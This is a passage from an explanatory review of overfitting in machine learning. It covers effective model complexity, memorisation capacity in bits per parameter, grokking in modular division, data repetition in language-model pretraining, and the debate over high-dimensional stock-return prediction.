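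Kubo and colleagues looked for an explanation of the difference in the networks' internal activity. In the five- and seven-layer networks, correctly and wrongly labelled images of the same class produced increasingly different activity in the deeper layers. They suggest that a small part of the network learns the real pattern and the rest memorises the errors. But the five-layer network separated the two groups about as well as the seven-layer one and had no second descent, so separation alone is not enough to produce one. The networks also differed in depth, width and length of training, which makes it hard to isolate a cause.

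Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, offer another explanation for test error that rises and falls during training. They separate the layers that build an internal representation of the input from the final layer that turns it into an answer. To find which part is at fault, they train a fresh, regularised final layer on the same representation and compare its accuracy with the network's own. In the double descent example they examined, the representation got worse and the final layer was poorly matched to it. They traced both problems to a non-standard training recipe. This agrees with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that the second descent during training needed wrong labels, and suggests that the effect depends more on such recipes than on long training itself.

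## How much networks can fit, measured against the information in the data

The parameter-count account assumes that a model can fit about as many examples as it has parameters, which holds exactly for linear regression. Researchers can test this assumption for a neural network by measuring its effective model complexity (EMC). They can also measure how many bits the network can store and compare that with the information in its training data.

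### Finding the largest sample a network can fit

Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, first trained each network on a small sample. If it classified every example correctly, they retrained it from new random weights on a larger, freshly drawn sample, and repeated this until it failed. After a failure they tried three more random seeds, in case the first run had been unlucky. The network's EMC is the size of the largest sample it fitted perfectly. Requiring only 98% of the examples to be correct made little difference.

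A network can also fail to fit its data because training stopped too early, so they accepted a run only if it met three conditions. The gradient, which measures how steeply the loss changes as the weights move, had to be close to zero. The average training loss had to go ten passes through the data without falling. The loss also could not curve downwards in any direction by more than a small tolerance, because that would mean training had stalled at a point from which the loss could still fall. Nakkiran and colleagues did not make this last check. A run can meet all three conditions and still end at a poor solution, so EMC measures how many examples the network can fit through training, and other weights might fit more.

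Most of the experiments used 20 million synthetic images in ten classes, because ordinary image sets are too small for large networks. With random labels, the networks fitted far fewer examples than they had parameters. The number they fitted grew roughly in proportion to the parameter count, as in linear regression, but more slowly. With the true labels, fully connected networks still fitted fewer examples than they had parameters, while convolutional networks fitted more. Whether a network has "too many" parameters for its sample therefore depends on the labels and the architecture as well as on the parameter count and sample size.

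### What changes the limit

The same networks fitted many more examples from some data sets than from others. They fitted the most from tables of data, such as records of forest cover or income. Among image sets, they fitted the most from MNIST digits, which networks classify almost perfectly, and the fewest from ImageNet photographs.

To find out why, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way. Convolutional networks then fitted fewer examples, but fully connected networks fitted as many as before, because only convolutional networks use the positions of neighbouring pixels. When they replaced the images with random noise, both kinds of network fitted more examples. The researchers suggest this is because random points in a high-dimensional space lie far apart, which makes them easier to separate.

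Convolutional networks fitted more examples per parameter than fully connected networks or vision transformers (transformers adapted to images). They did so even with random labels, so their advantage doesn't come only from being suited to photographs. Adding parameters as new layers raised capacity more than adding the same number by widening existing layers.

Networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using a small batch of examples at a time, fitted more correctly labelled images than networks trained with gradient descent on the whole training set. This happened even though many researchers treat the randomness of small batches as regularisation, which should reduce flexibility. The advantage disappeared with random labels, so small batches seem to help training find the real pattern without making it better at memorising.

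Regularisation did not always reduce capacity either. Weight decay reduced it, as did label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly less confident answers. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, improved generalisation but left capacity unchanged, even on random labels. A network can therefore overfit less while remaining just as able to memorise, and EMC will not reflect the difference.

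### True labels, random labels and generalisation

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues calculated the percentage by which each network's EMC rose when they replaced random labels with true ones. A larger rise predicted a smaller gap between training and test accuracy, with a correlation of −0.93 for convolutional networks and −0.87 for fully connected ones.

A calculation shows why the two should go together. Suppose a network can store 33,200 bits. A random label from ten classes carries log₂10 = 3.32 bits, so the network can fit 10,000 random labels. Now suppose that a rule gives the right class for 80% of the images, and that the remaining labels are spread evenly over the other nine classes. Someone who has the rule needs only 1.36 bits per image to record the true labels:

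−0.8·log₂0.8 − 0.2·log₂0.2 + 0.2·log₂9 = 1.36

If the rule takes up little of the network's capacity, the same network can fit about 24,500 true labels. The better the rule predicts new images, the less the network has to store about each added image.

This makes the correlation less surprising, since enlarging the sample partly tests whether the network can already predict the new examples. But EMC uses no separate test labels. It also differs between real and random labels, so it passes Zhang and colleagues' check, which the parameter count fails.

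### Measuring capacity in bits

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) directly measured how much language models store. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and these probabilities determine how many bits are needed to encode a text. A text with probability q under the model takes −log₂q bits, so the better the model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes.

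A model may encode a text in few bits because it has stored that particular text, which Morris and colleagues call unintended memorisation, or because it has learned something about language that would help with any text, which they call generalisation. To separate the two, they compare the model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language, so the result depends on how well the reference model does this. Suppose a passage takes 200 bits with no knowledge of language, 80 bits under the reference model and 50 bits under the trained model. Then generalisation accounts for 120 of the 150 bits saved, and unintended memorisation accounts for the other 30.

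Random strings remove this difficulty because they have no pattern to learn. Each string has 64 tokens, each equally likely to be any of 2,048 possibilities, so a token carries 11 bits and a string carries 704. A model that has not seen a string cannot encode it in fewer than 704 bits on average, and any reduction below that must come from storing the string. Morris and colleagues trained models on more and more strings until the total number of bits saved stopped rising, and took this plateau as the model's capacity.

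For GPT-style models, the plateau came at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a million parameters can store 3.6 million bits, or about 5,100 strings. If it trains on 10,000 strings, it can store only about half of the 7 million bits they contain. Training in 32-bit precision instead of 16-bit raised the estimate only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, about an eighth of the most a 32-bit weight can hold.

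### When the data outgrow the model

Morris and colleagues then trained models on real text and found that double descent began when the information in the training set exceeded the model's capacity in bits. They suggest that a model that can no longer store every passage separately has to store what the passages share, and so starts to generalise. A later version of the paper, *How much can language models memorize?*, covers hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters and reports that unintended memorisation falls once a model reaches capacity.

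This corrects the revised parameter-count account without abandoning it. Parameters still set the threshold, but the comparison is between the bits a model can store and the bits of information in the data, so the effect of sample size depends on how much information each example carries. A thousand long passages can fill a model's capacity when a thousand short ones would not.

The same arithmetic applies to a modern language model with 8 billion parameters:

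8,000,000,000 × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 GB

A model of this size may have trained on about 7 TB of text, around 1,900 times its capacity. Text is predictable, so it contains much less information than its size on disk suggests. Even compressed to a tenth of its size, the text would still be about 190 times the model's capacity. The model can therefore memorise some passages, but not most of its training text. This calculation assumes that a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter also holds for models larger than those in the experiments.

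Capacity doesn't determine whether test error peaks near the threshold. Cheng and Spiegel trained five-layer convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 images with entirely random labels. Near the threshold, ordinary training gave a test cross-entropy of 8.66. As with their trees, averaging over many sampled models removed the peak, this time using a noisy form of gradient descent that favours small weights to sample them, and the cross-entropy fell to 2.30. The architecture, number of parameters and information in the labels were the same in both cases, so the peak depended on how training used the network's capacity.

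### Bits per parameter in other set-ups

Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the random-string experiment in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, using a model with 2.2 million parameters. When they trained all the weights, the model stored 3.95 bits per parameter, close to the earlier figure. They also trained adapters, which are small sets of new weights added to a model whose own weights stay frozen. Adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter.

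Adapters of nearly the same size stored different amounts depending on where they sat in the network. An adapter of 38,400 parameters in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, stored 3.06 bits per parameter. One of 36,864 parameters in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, stored 2.03. Training only a set of vectors placed before the input stored 0.19. Measured storage was 14% to 34% lower after 16,000 training steps than after 256,000, when it was still rising slowly.

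Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, looked for the smallest one-layer transformer that could memorise a set of random facts. Each fact linked a subject and a relation to an object, such as "Paris" and "capital of" to "France". Counting all the parameters, they found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for every set of 1,560 facts or more, so capacity was roughly linear in the number of parameters. The width the network needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, but the network also had a table with one vector for every entity, and the table grew in proportion to the facts. For 49,920 facts, the network had a width of 19 and about 321,000 parameters, 99% of them in the table.

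They also kept the number of facts at 9,216 and varied only the number of entities and relations. The smallest workable width was 6 for 9,216 entities with one relation, and 45 for 96 entities with 96 relations. Using their formula for network size, this works out to about 2.2 and 1.8 bits per parameter, respectively. The amount stored per parameter therefore differed by about a fifth, although the width differed more than sevenfold.

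Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured a capacity of only 0.785 bits per parameter in small two-layer transformers that learned random labels. They trained with strong weight decay and dropout, which may both have reduced capacity. The table compares these estimates.

| Source | What the researchers trained | What it stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | GPT-style models | Random strings | About 3.6 |
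| Tan and colleagues | All weights of a small GPT-style model | Random strings | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues | Adapters on the same model | Random strings | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Tan and colleagues | Vectors placed before the input | Random strings | 0.19 |
| Basareh and colleagues | One-layer transformers | Random facts | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Song and Ye | Two-layer transformers | Random labels | 0.785 |

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a capacity range of two to four bits per parameter from earlier work. It uses the relationship between a model's size and the number of facts it stores to estimate the parameter counts of models whose size is undisclosed.

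Within each set-up, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, which supports the parameter-count account. Song and Ye's measurements at six network widths lay almost exactly on a straight line, and Tan and colleagues' largest type of adapter stored 3.40 bits per parameter on both a 2.2-million-parameter model and an 8.1-million-parameter one. But the amount stored per parameter differs fivefold between whole networks, so it has to be measured for each architecture and training procedure.

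### Capacity that training leaves unused

A network can store far less about its training data than its capacity allows. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 three-digit additions, or 1,100 parameters per example. At two bits per parameter, it could have stored over 4 million bits. Accuracy on new additions rose from 77% to about 95%. To measure how much the adapter had stored about its particular examples, they calculated how many fewer bits it needed to encode the training answers than the answers to new additions, then subtracted the same difference for adapters trained on other sums. The result was about 193 bits, or a tenth of a bit per example.

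They then planted random two-digit codes in the data for a different task, where answering correctly required memorising the code. An adapter of the same size stored 92% of the bits in these codes. So an adapter of this size could memorise when the data required it, but it stored very little about individual examples when they followed a rule the model could already mostly apply.

The training method affected memorisation even when accuracy was the same. Tan and colleagues also trained the adapter on the additions by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers that the model produces itself. The adapter reached 94% accuracy and stored about 57 bits of information specific to its training examples. It stored none of the planted codes, because the model rarely or never produced them and so received almost no reward for them.

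Basareh and colleagues found that regular facts need smaller networks than random ones, but only when the training settings are thoroughly tuned. In one data set every relation was symmetric, like "sibling of", so each fact implied another. In another, some facts followed from two others, as "grandmother of" follows from "mother of" and "parent of". With thorough tuning, both data sets needed a narrower network than the same number of random facts, from 360 facts upwards. When the researchers tuned only the learning rate and the batch size, regular and random facts needed the same width.

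### A race between memorising and generalising

If a network needs enough capacity to memorise its data before it can overfit, the information in the data should predict the size at which overfitting starts. Song and Ye tested this with modular division, where the exact information in the labels is easy to calculate. For a prime number p, the answer to a/b is the whole number c between 0 and p − 1 for which b × c leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. With p = 7, for instance, 3/5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10 leaves a remainder of 3. (The letter p here stands for the prime and not for the parameter count.)

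They trained each network on half of all the possible pairs. For the prime 113 there are 113 × 112 = 12,656 pairs, so the training set has 6,328. The vocabulary has 115 symbols, one for each number and two for the division and equals signs. If the answers were random, recording them would take

6,328 × log₂115 = 6,328 × 6.85 ≈ 43,300 bits

At 0.785 bits per parameter, a network needs about 55,000 parameters to store this much. Song and Ye expected that smaller networks could not memorise the training set. A natural guess is that larger networks would show grokking, meaning they would memorise the training set first and generalise later.

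Many networks large enough to memorise the data generalised to new pairs as soon as they fitted the training pairs. For the prime 107, the estimated matching size is about 49,000 parameters. A network with about 137,000 parameters, nearly three times as many, still generalised without delay in at least one run out of ten.

Song and Ye explain this as a race. They measured how many passes through the data a network needed to fit random labels containing the same amount of information, and how many it needed to answer new division problems correctly. The time to memorise depended mainly on the fraction f of the network's capacity that the labels would fill:

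passes to memorise ≈ 12 × e^(11.1f)

A network of about 552,000 parameters would use a tenth of its capacity to memorise the labels for the prime 113, and the formula gives 37 passes for this. A network of 110,000 parameters would use half of its capacity and need about 3,100 passes. Both networks can memorise the labels, but the smaller one does so slowly enough that it can learn the general rule first. As networks grow, the time to memorise falls faster than the time to generalise, so above some size they memorise first and generalise later.

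Song and Ye compared the size at which the two times crossed with the size at which grokking first appeared in all ten runs. Across ten primes from 97 to 139, the two sizes were in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.99). The crossing point was typically 48% too high, so it predicts the trend better than the exact size. The forecast is not fully independent, because the time to generalise and the delay come from the same training runs. With other settings for weight decay, the prediction was typically 2.7 times too high, and Song and Ye could not determine both sizes in more than half of the cases.

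They tested their formulas more firmly on larger primes, which they had not used for fitting. The number of training pairs grows with the square of the prime, so memorising takes longer, while the fitted time to generalise falls slightly. The formulas implied that above a prime of about 168 (95% interval 149 to 193) the two times would never cross, and no network of any size would grok in every run. In the experiments, the range of sizes with consistent grokking narrowed as the prime grew. Five cases between 173 and 191 still showed a delay in all ten runs, but no size they tried at 193, 197 or 199 did.

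This result depends on the number of runs because it requires every run to show a delay, and each extra run is another chance to see none. At the prime 199, 30 of the 190 runs still showed a delay. Grokking had become unreliable at the larger primes but had not disappeared.

The simplest form of either account does not fully explain this result. Parameter count roughly predicts when a network is large enough to memorise its training data, but not whether it will. A measure of flexibility based only on the largest sample a network can fit has the same problem. To predict whether a network will memorise, the measure also has to include how quickly training reaches a solution that memorises compared with one that follows the pattern.

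### What random labels leave out

These capacity estimates are lower bounds, because they record only what one training method achieved in a limited time. Basareh and colleagues cite a study by Allen-Zhu and Li in which transformers stored two bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training and one bit when it appeared 100 times. Conditions that seem unrelated to storage can also matter. An adapter that Tan and colleagues attached to a frozen model with random weights stored 0.71 bits per parameter. When they also let training adjust a single number that scaled the model's outputs, the same adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter.

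Most of the networks were also small. Basareh and colleagues stopped at 49,920 facts and don't claim that their logarithmic law continues beyond that. Tan and colleagues tested adapters on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but trained these adapters for less time than the adapters on the small models.

The number of bits in the labels does not fully determine how hard they are to fit. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into fewer, larger ones and gave the images random labels. The network fitted more examples when there were more classes, even though a random label carries 6.6 bits with 100 classes and only 3.3 with ten. A network with a fixed capacity in bits should have fitted fewer. Their explanation is that with few classes, random labels force the network to give the same answer to many images that look different.

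Information content also depends on what the person counting it already knows. The figure of 43,300 bits for the prime 113 is calculated as if the answers followed no rule, but anyone who knows how to divide can produce the whole table from one short instruction. Song and Ye do not study this other measure of complexity, the length of the shortest rule that produces the labels. Their formula gives the same number of bits for a division table and a random table of the same size, but a network can learn to answer unseen pairs only from the division table.

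## Evidence from large-scale training and from forecasting practice

Researchers trained most of the networks described so far to study overfitting. People who build language models or forecast stock returns just want good predictions, and their ratios of examples to parameters are at opposite extremes. A language model may have thousands of training examples per parameter, while one well-known model of stock returns has 1,000 parameters per example.

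### Tokens per parameter

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict each token of a large body of text from the tokens before it. The model makes one prediction per token, so the sample size n is the number of training tokens. The loss is the average cross-entropy over these predictions.

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) found that the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more text was to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. This is known as the Chinchilla result, after the model they trained. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) note in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that developers who want a model that takes little compute to run now use about 2,000 tokens per parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters would train on 160 billion tokens at the first ratio and 16 trillion at the second.

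Neither ratio is a safety margin against overfitting. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to many training runs:

loss = E + A/p^α + B/n^β

All five constants in the formula are positive, so if n stays the same, a larger p always lowers the predicted loss. The formula therefore cannot predict overfitting. Training compute grows with p × n, and about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. Developers moved to more tokens per parameter because a small model costs less to run, and extra text makes up for some of the lost size.

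Both accounts predict little overfitting in these runs. In linear regression, 20 examples per parameter give an excess error of about 5% of the noise variance, and 2,000 would give 0.05%. The flexibility account gives a reason that doesn't depend on the ratio of examples to parameters. In a single pass, the model trains on each batch of text once. Its loss on a batch is measured before its weights are adjusted, when the text is still new to it, so training loss and test loss are the same on average. Each token also affects the weights through only one small step, which leaves the model little opportunity to fit that token in particular.

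Test loss early in a training run distinguishes the two explanations. A model that will finish at 20 tokens per parameter has trained on one token per parameter after a twentieth of the run. If only parameter count and sample size mattered, test loss should peak around that point, but it usually keeps falling.

A single pass through the training data doesn't completely prevent overfitting. Kim and colleagues point to a 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues in which, beyond some size, larger models had a higher loss after one pass through a fixed amount of text. Real training sets also repeat some text, as Min (2026) notes in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, because the web contains duplicates and developers deliberately repeat good sources.

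### Repeating the same text

Kim and colleagues cite estimates that each year web text grows by 3% while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold. Developers who run out of new text can train on the old text again, but the model may then memorise it.

A 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues is usually cited for a limit of about four passes through the training data. In a run from *Parallel Scaling Law for Language Models* (2025), test loss jumped at the start of the fifth pass through a collection of web pages while training loss fell, which is consistent with that limit. But the limit varies widely. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), a model with about half a token per parameter reached its lowest test loss at pass 16 of 100, and the loss then rose well above its value after one pass.

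Larger models start to overfit after fewer passes. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes this with a fitted formula for diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked words instead of predicting the next one. The pass at which overfitting peaks is proportional to

n^a / p^b

where n counts only distinct tokens, and a and b are positive. This is close to what the parameter-count account predicts, since overfitting comes sooner when p is large and later when n is large. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports the same pattern in runs of up to 1,000 passes, and adds that a model's abilities usually decline much later than its test loss starts to rise.

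Overfitting sooner doesn't mean predicting worse. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) compares models of several sizes on pools of 100 million tokens of German, French, Swahili and mathematical text. In every case the larger models overfitted earlier but reached a lower minimum loss. Min found the same with a billion tokens of English web text:

| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Lowest test loss, original recipe | Best pass, original recipe | Best pass, adapted recipe |
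|---|---|---|---|---|
| 153 million | 6.5 | 3.332 | 112 | 240 |
| 474 million | 2.1 | 3.093 | 32 | 80 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 2.977 | 20 | 32 |

A larger model probably learns more from each pass over the data, both the general pattern and the particular sentences, so it reaches its best performance sooner, and that performance is better.

### Changing the recipe

Min's adapted recipe trained on the same billion tokens but cut the documents into new sequences on every pass, so the model never saw exactly the same sequence twice. With 512 sequences per batch, the best loss of the 1.5-billion-parameter model was 3.205 when every pass repeated the same batches in the same order, 3.124 when Min shuffled the sequences, and 3.064 when Min cut new ones. The best pass moved from 8 to 24. The adapted recipe also used one set of word vectors for both input and output, and applied weight decay to it.

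Batch size had an even larger effect. Reducing the batch from 512 sequences to 64 cut the larger model's best loss from 3.124 to 2.977. Late in training, the model trained with large batches had a lower training loss but a higher test loss, so it was overfitting. According to Min, the random variation between small batches acts as regularisation. Batches of 16 were too small, because the extra training steps lowered the training loss but raised the test loss.

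Kim and colleagues restricted their models to 200 million tokens. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even though they chose the number of passes separately for each size. They then tuned the weight decay as well. The best values were 0.8 for 150 million parameters and 3.2, about 30 times the usual setting, for the two largest models. After this tuning, each larger model had a lower loss, in line with

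loss = 3.43 + 0.05/p^1.02

where p is in billions. The formula gives about 3.78 for 150 million parameters and 3.47 for 1.4 billion. The largest model had seven parameters for every token, 140 times Chinchilla's ratio. Nakkiran and colleagues had proved a similar result for linear regression, where larger models are never worse if the penalty is right. The limit of 3.43 is less certain than the trend, because Kim and colleagues estimated three constants from four model sizes.

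They also trained several 300-million-parameter models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. Three such models, with 900 million parameters in total, did better than 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The models in the best large groups were trained longer and with less weight decay than the best single model. Each therefore overfitted more on its own, but their average was better, as with the overfitted trees in a random forest.

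The two studies got different results on weight decay. Min found that heavy decay helped when batches were large, but near the best batch size, 0.3 was the best value for the first pass and remained so throughout. Small batches may already provide much of the regularisation that Kim and colleagues got from weight decay. This would fit the flexibility account, but the results can't confirm it because neither study measured flexibility directly.

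Other methods act on the data or the amount of computation. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added a second training task in which the model predicts the next token with random parts of the input removed. They estimate that this helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much distinct text. They also found that the Chinchilla formula, which adds separate terms for p and n, fits repeated-data experiments poorly, and that a formula in which the two interact fits much better. In *Parallel Scaling Law for Language Models*, a 3-billion-parameter model that processed each input twice in parallel lost less accuracy to overfitting than a 5-billion-parameter model that processed it once. This favours the parameter-count account, since the extra computation did less harm than the extra parameters.

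Min's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained on at most 3 billion distinct tokens, thousands of times less text than a large commercial model uses. Extrapolating to a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion distinct tokens, Min estimated that the best stopping point would be about 214 passes through the data, which would take more than 22 years. Min calls the figure illustrative, and it is unlikely to be tested soon.

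### 12,000 features and 12 months

Stock returns are much harder to predict, because they are very noisy and the history is short. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) argued that simple models severely understate how predictable the market is, compared with models that have more parameters than observations.

Kelly (2025) describes the experiment in *The Virtue of Complexity*, a set of lecture slides. It used monthly US stock market returns from 1926 to 2020 and 15 predictors, such as inflation and the dividend-price ratio. The predictors were converted into as many as 12,000 random Fourier features, the wave functions that Belkin and colleagues had applied to images. Each month, a ridge regression on those features used only the previous 12 months of data to forecast the next return, and a hypothetical investor bought shares in proportion to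 the forecast.

The strategy's risk rose sharply near 12 features, where the number of features equals the sample size, and fell beyond that. Its average return and its Sharpe ratio (the average return above a safe investment, divided by its standard deviation) both kept rising with the number of features. With 12,000 features, the annualized Sharpe ratio was about 0.4. Kelly's advice is to "use the largest P you can compute", where P is the number of features.

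The argument for this advice is that nobody knows the true relation between the predictors and returns, and more features approximate it better. According to 양's (2025) seminar slides, *Virtue of Complexity*, under the theory the Sharpe ratio rises with complexity if the model leaves out part of the true relation, but falls if the model includes everything relevant. In linear regression, too, the better side of the threshold depended on what the model omitted.

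With 1,000 parameters per observation, the older parameter-count account predicts a disaster, so the result looked like strong evidence against it. Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, argued that the model had learned almost nothing from its 12 months of data. When features outnumber observations, the unpenalised forecast is a weighted sum of the returns in the window:

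forecast = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₁₂r₁₂

Here r₁ is the latest return. The weights depend on how closely this month's predictors resemble those of each earlier month. With thousands of random features, the similarity between two months with predictors x and x′ is approximately

exp(−2‖x − x′‖²)

Most of the predictors change slowly, so the latest month is usually the most similar and gets the largest weight. This produces a momentum strategy, which buys more after the market has risen. When the predictors are volatile, the months are less alike and all the weights shrink, so the strategy buys less.

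Nagel imitated the 12,000-feature model with a simple rule that gives the latest return a weight of 12/78, the one before it 11/78, and so on down to 1/78, then divides the total by the average variance of the predictors. Nagel then tested whether each strategy earned an extra return beyond what its exposure to the market explains. The t-statistic was 2.4 for the large model and 3.7 for the simple rule, both above the conventional significance threshold of about 2. After Nagel also controlled for the simple rule, the large model's extra return fell by about two thirds and its t-statistic fell to 0.9.

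Nagel ran two further tests on altered data. The first added a simulated component to the returns so that gains tended to reverse in the following months. The model still bet on momentum, and its returns beyond its market exposure were negative. The second replaced the predictors with versions that had lost most of their predictive content but still changed slowly and were volatile in the same periods. The model did nearly as well as with the original predictors.

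The model in the reversal test is a linear smoother, so its weights on past returns don't depend on what those returns were. Such a model can still learn from a long history by finding distant months that resembled the present one and averaging what happened next, as Nagel accepts. It fails here because, in a 12-month window, the similar months are nearly always just the recent ones.

### The reply and later studies

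Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, answered that the criticisms have "little bearing" on the original theory or findings. They distinguish nominal complexity, the number of parameters, from effective complexity. Yang's slides set out their answers to Nagel. They call the simple rule a distillation of the complex model, and say that a model will naturally miss a pattern if someone changes the returns but not the predictors. They also report that performance disappeared when they used fake predictors with the same persistence and correlations as the real ones.

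That last result conflicts with Nagel's second test, possibly because Nagel's altered predictors were volatile in the same periods as the originals, as the momentum explanation requires, and the fake ones may not have been. The distillation reply is partly convincing, because Nagel designed the simple rule after studying the large model, but it doesn't show that the large model learned the rule from past returns.

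Nagel summarises other criticisms. Buncic averaged the forecasts from many random sets of features before measuring performance, and found that the advantage of complexity disappeared. Kelly and Malamud replied that an average of many small models is itself a complex model. This is a reasonable point, and it makes the parameter count even harder to interpret. Fallahgoul derived bounds suggesting that a model can't learn a complex relation from samples this small.

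Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, repeated the experiment with an intercept, a constant term that the penalty doesn't shrink, which the original model lacked. Test error peaked at p = n and then fell, but even with 12,000 features the unpenalised model did slightly worse than forecasting the average return of the past 12 months. When they chose the penalty by cross-validation, it was the largest one available in 48% of months. The median number of effective parameters was about 2.5, compared with one for a model that contains only the constant.

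Test error can show a second descent even if no feature predicts returns. In that case all the excess error comes from fitted noise, and under the formula for independent Gaussian inputs it is 12/11,987 of the noise variance, or about 0.1%. A very large unpenalised model then makes almost the same forecast as the constant alone. Test error falls as p grows because the features affect the forecast less and less, so a second descent is not evidence that the model has found a pattern.

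Guo and colleagues conclude that the standard predictors have no real forecasting power. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, offer a reason for doubt: a model trained on a small sample can fail even when returns are predictable. Bryzgalova (2026), discussing the paper, gives their bound as

R²\* ≥ (R² + L)/(1 + L)

where R² is the share of variation that the model explains on new data, R²\* is the share that the best possible forecast would explain, and L measures how much the model overfits. If R² is −1% and L is 5%, the best forecast would explain at least 3.8%. So a failed forecast doesn't prove that returns are unpredictable, though the bound doesn't make the failed forecast any more useful.

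A longer training window gives a complex model more data to learn from, but Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* that it also brings in older data from a market that may have changed since. If the market has changed, the sample size n is a poor guide to how much a model can learn from the data, because the old months come from a different distribution than the month being predicted.

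Neither side thinks that 12,000 parameters made the model wildly overfit, and both say that its effective complexity is much lower than its parameter count. They disagree about whether it learned anything. The flexibility account explains why the forecasts were moderate, but low flexibility can't help a model learn a signal that 12 observations don't contain.

### Choosing with a test set

In *Overfitting to theories of overfitting* (2025), Benjamin Recht, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, rejects both accounts as practical guides. He accepts the bias-variance formula but says that neither term has to rise when the other falls. He tells teachers to stop saying that a model needs fewer parameters than data points, and to stop warning about "some spooky model complexity lurking around every corner". His procedure is to collect as much data as possible,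 set some aside as a test set, find many models that interpolate the rest, and choose the one with the lowest test error.

There is good evidence that test sets are reliable. The blog post *train test split* (2025) describes how Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set in the same way as the original and tried years of published models on it. Accuracy fell, but models that did better on the old test set generally did better on the new one too. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, including Recht, studied more than 100 competitions in which entrants repeatedly checked their models against the same held-out data. They found little sign of serious overfitting to that data.

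Hoeffding's inequality, which gave the description-length bound, helps to explain this. Suppose a researcher compares M models on m test examples, having trained them all without using the test set. With probability at least 1 − δ, every measured error rate is within

√[ln(2M/δ)/(2m)]

of the true one. With 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one model and 2.3 for a thousand. Comparing many models therefore costs little, provided that the test set is large and comes from the same source as future data.

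The usual reply is that a held-out set selects a model without explaining why that model did better. *Testing for Overfitting* (Schmidt, 2023) says that people who rely on held-out data usually justify it only heuristically. Recht himself says there is "a lot of magic" in finding good candidates. In Kim and colleagues' first experiment, the 600-million-parameter model had a lower held-out loss than the one with 1.4 billion. That ranking was correct, but it didn't prove that 1.4 billion parameters were too many for the data, because the larger model did better once it had enough weight decay. The test set could only rank the models that somebody had trained, and the idea that the larger one was too flexible suggested what to train next.

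An explanation of why a model works also helps predict when it will stop working. In Guo and colleagues' data, a strategy based on the average return of the previous 12 months had a Sharpe ratio of 0.52 from 1931 to 1974, against 0.46 for holding the market. From 1975 to 2020 it had 0.35, against 0.56 for the market. Someone relying on a test set from the first period would have chosen the strategy. Nagel's account of the 12,000-feature model gives a reason to expect the same problem, because it implies that the model's success depends on momentum continuing.

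Recht's insistence on interpolation also looks too narrow. Language models that make a single pass through their text don't interpolate it, and the interpolating models of stock returns did slightly worse than a constant forecast. His advice to compare models on held-out data still applies in both cases.

### When everything changes together

A developer with a larger budget usually trains a larger model on more text, filters the text better and tunes the settings again. If the new model predicts better, any of these changes could be responsible. Commercial language models have far fewer parameters than training tokens, so they don't test the claim that a model with more parameters than examples must overfit. Their success is consistent with both the flexibility and parameter-count explanations of overfitting.

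Kim and colleagues' largest model had seven parameters per token, yet it predicted new text better than the smaller ones. The older parameter-count account rules this out, so this one case is enough to refute it as a general rule. But their two comparisons of model size gave opposite results, depending on whether they tuned the weight decay. The effect of size therefore depends on the other settings, and researchers who report it need to say how they handled them.

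Min's experiments on batch size and on cutting new sequences come closer to isolating a cause, because they used the same model and the same billion tokens each time. They show that parameter count and sample size do not determine when overfitting starts. However, Min retuned the learning rate and weight decay for each version, so the experiments compare the best results of two recipes rather than runs that differed in one setting.

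The experiment is harder to run in finance because the US stock market has only one history, so researchers have to alter the data instead. Nagel used reversed returns. Guo and colleagues paired real returns with predictors from randomly chosen other periods, 100 times over. The model with the real predictors had a lower Sharpe ratio than about two thirds of the models with mismatched predictors.
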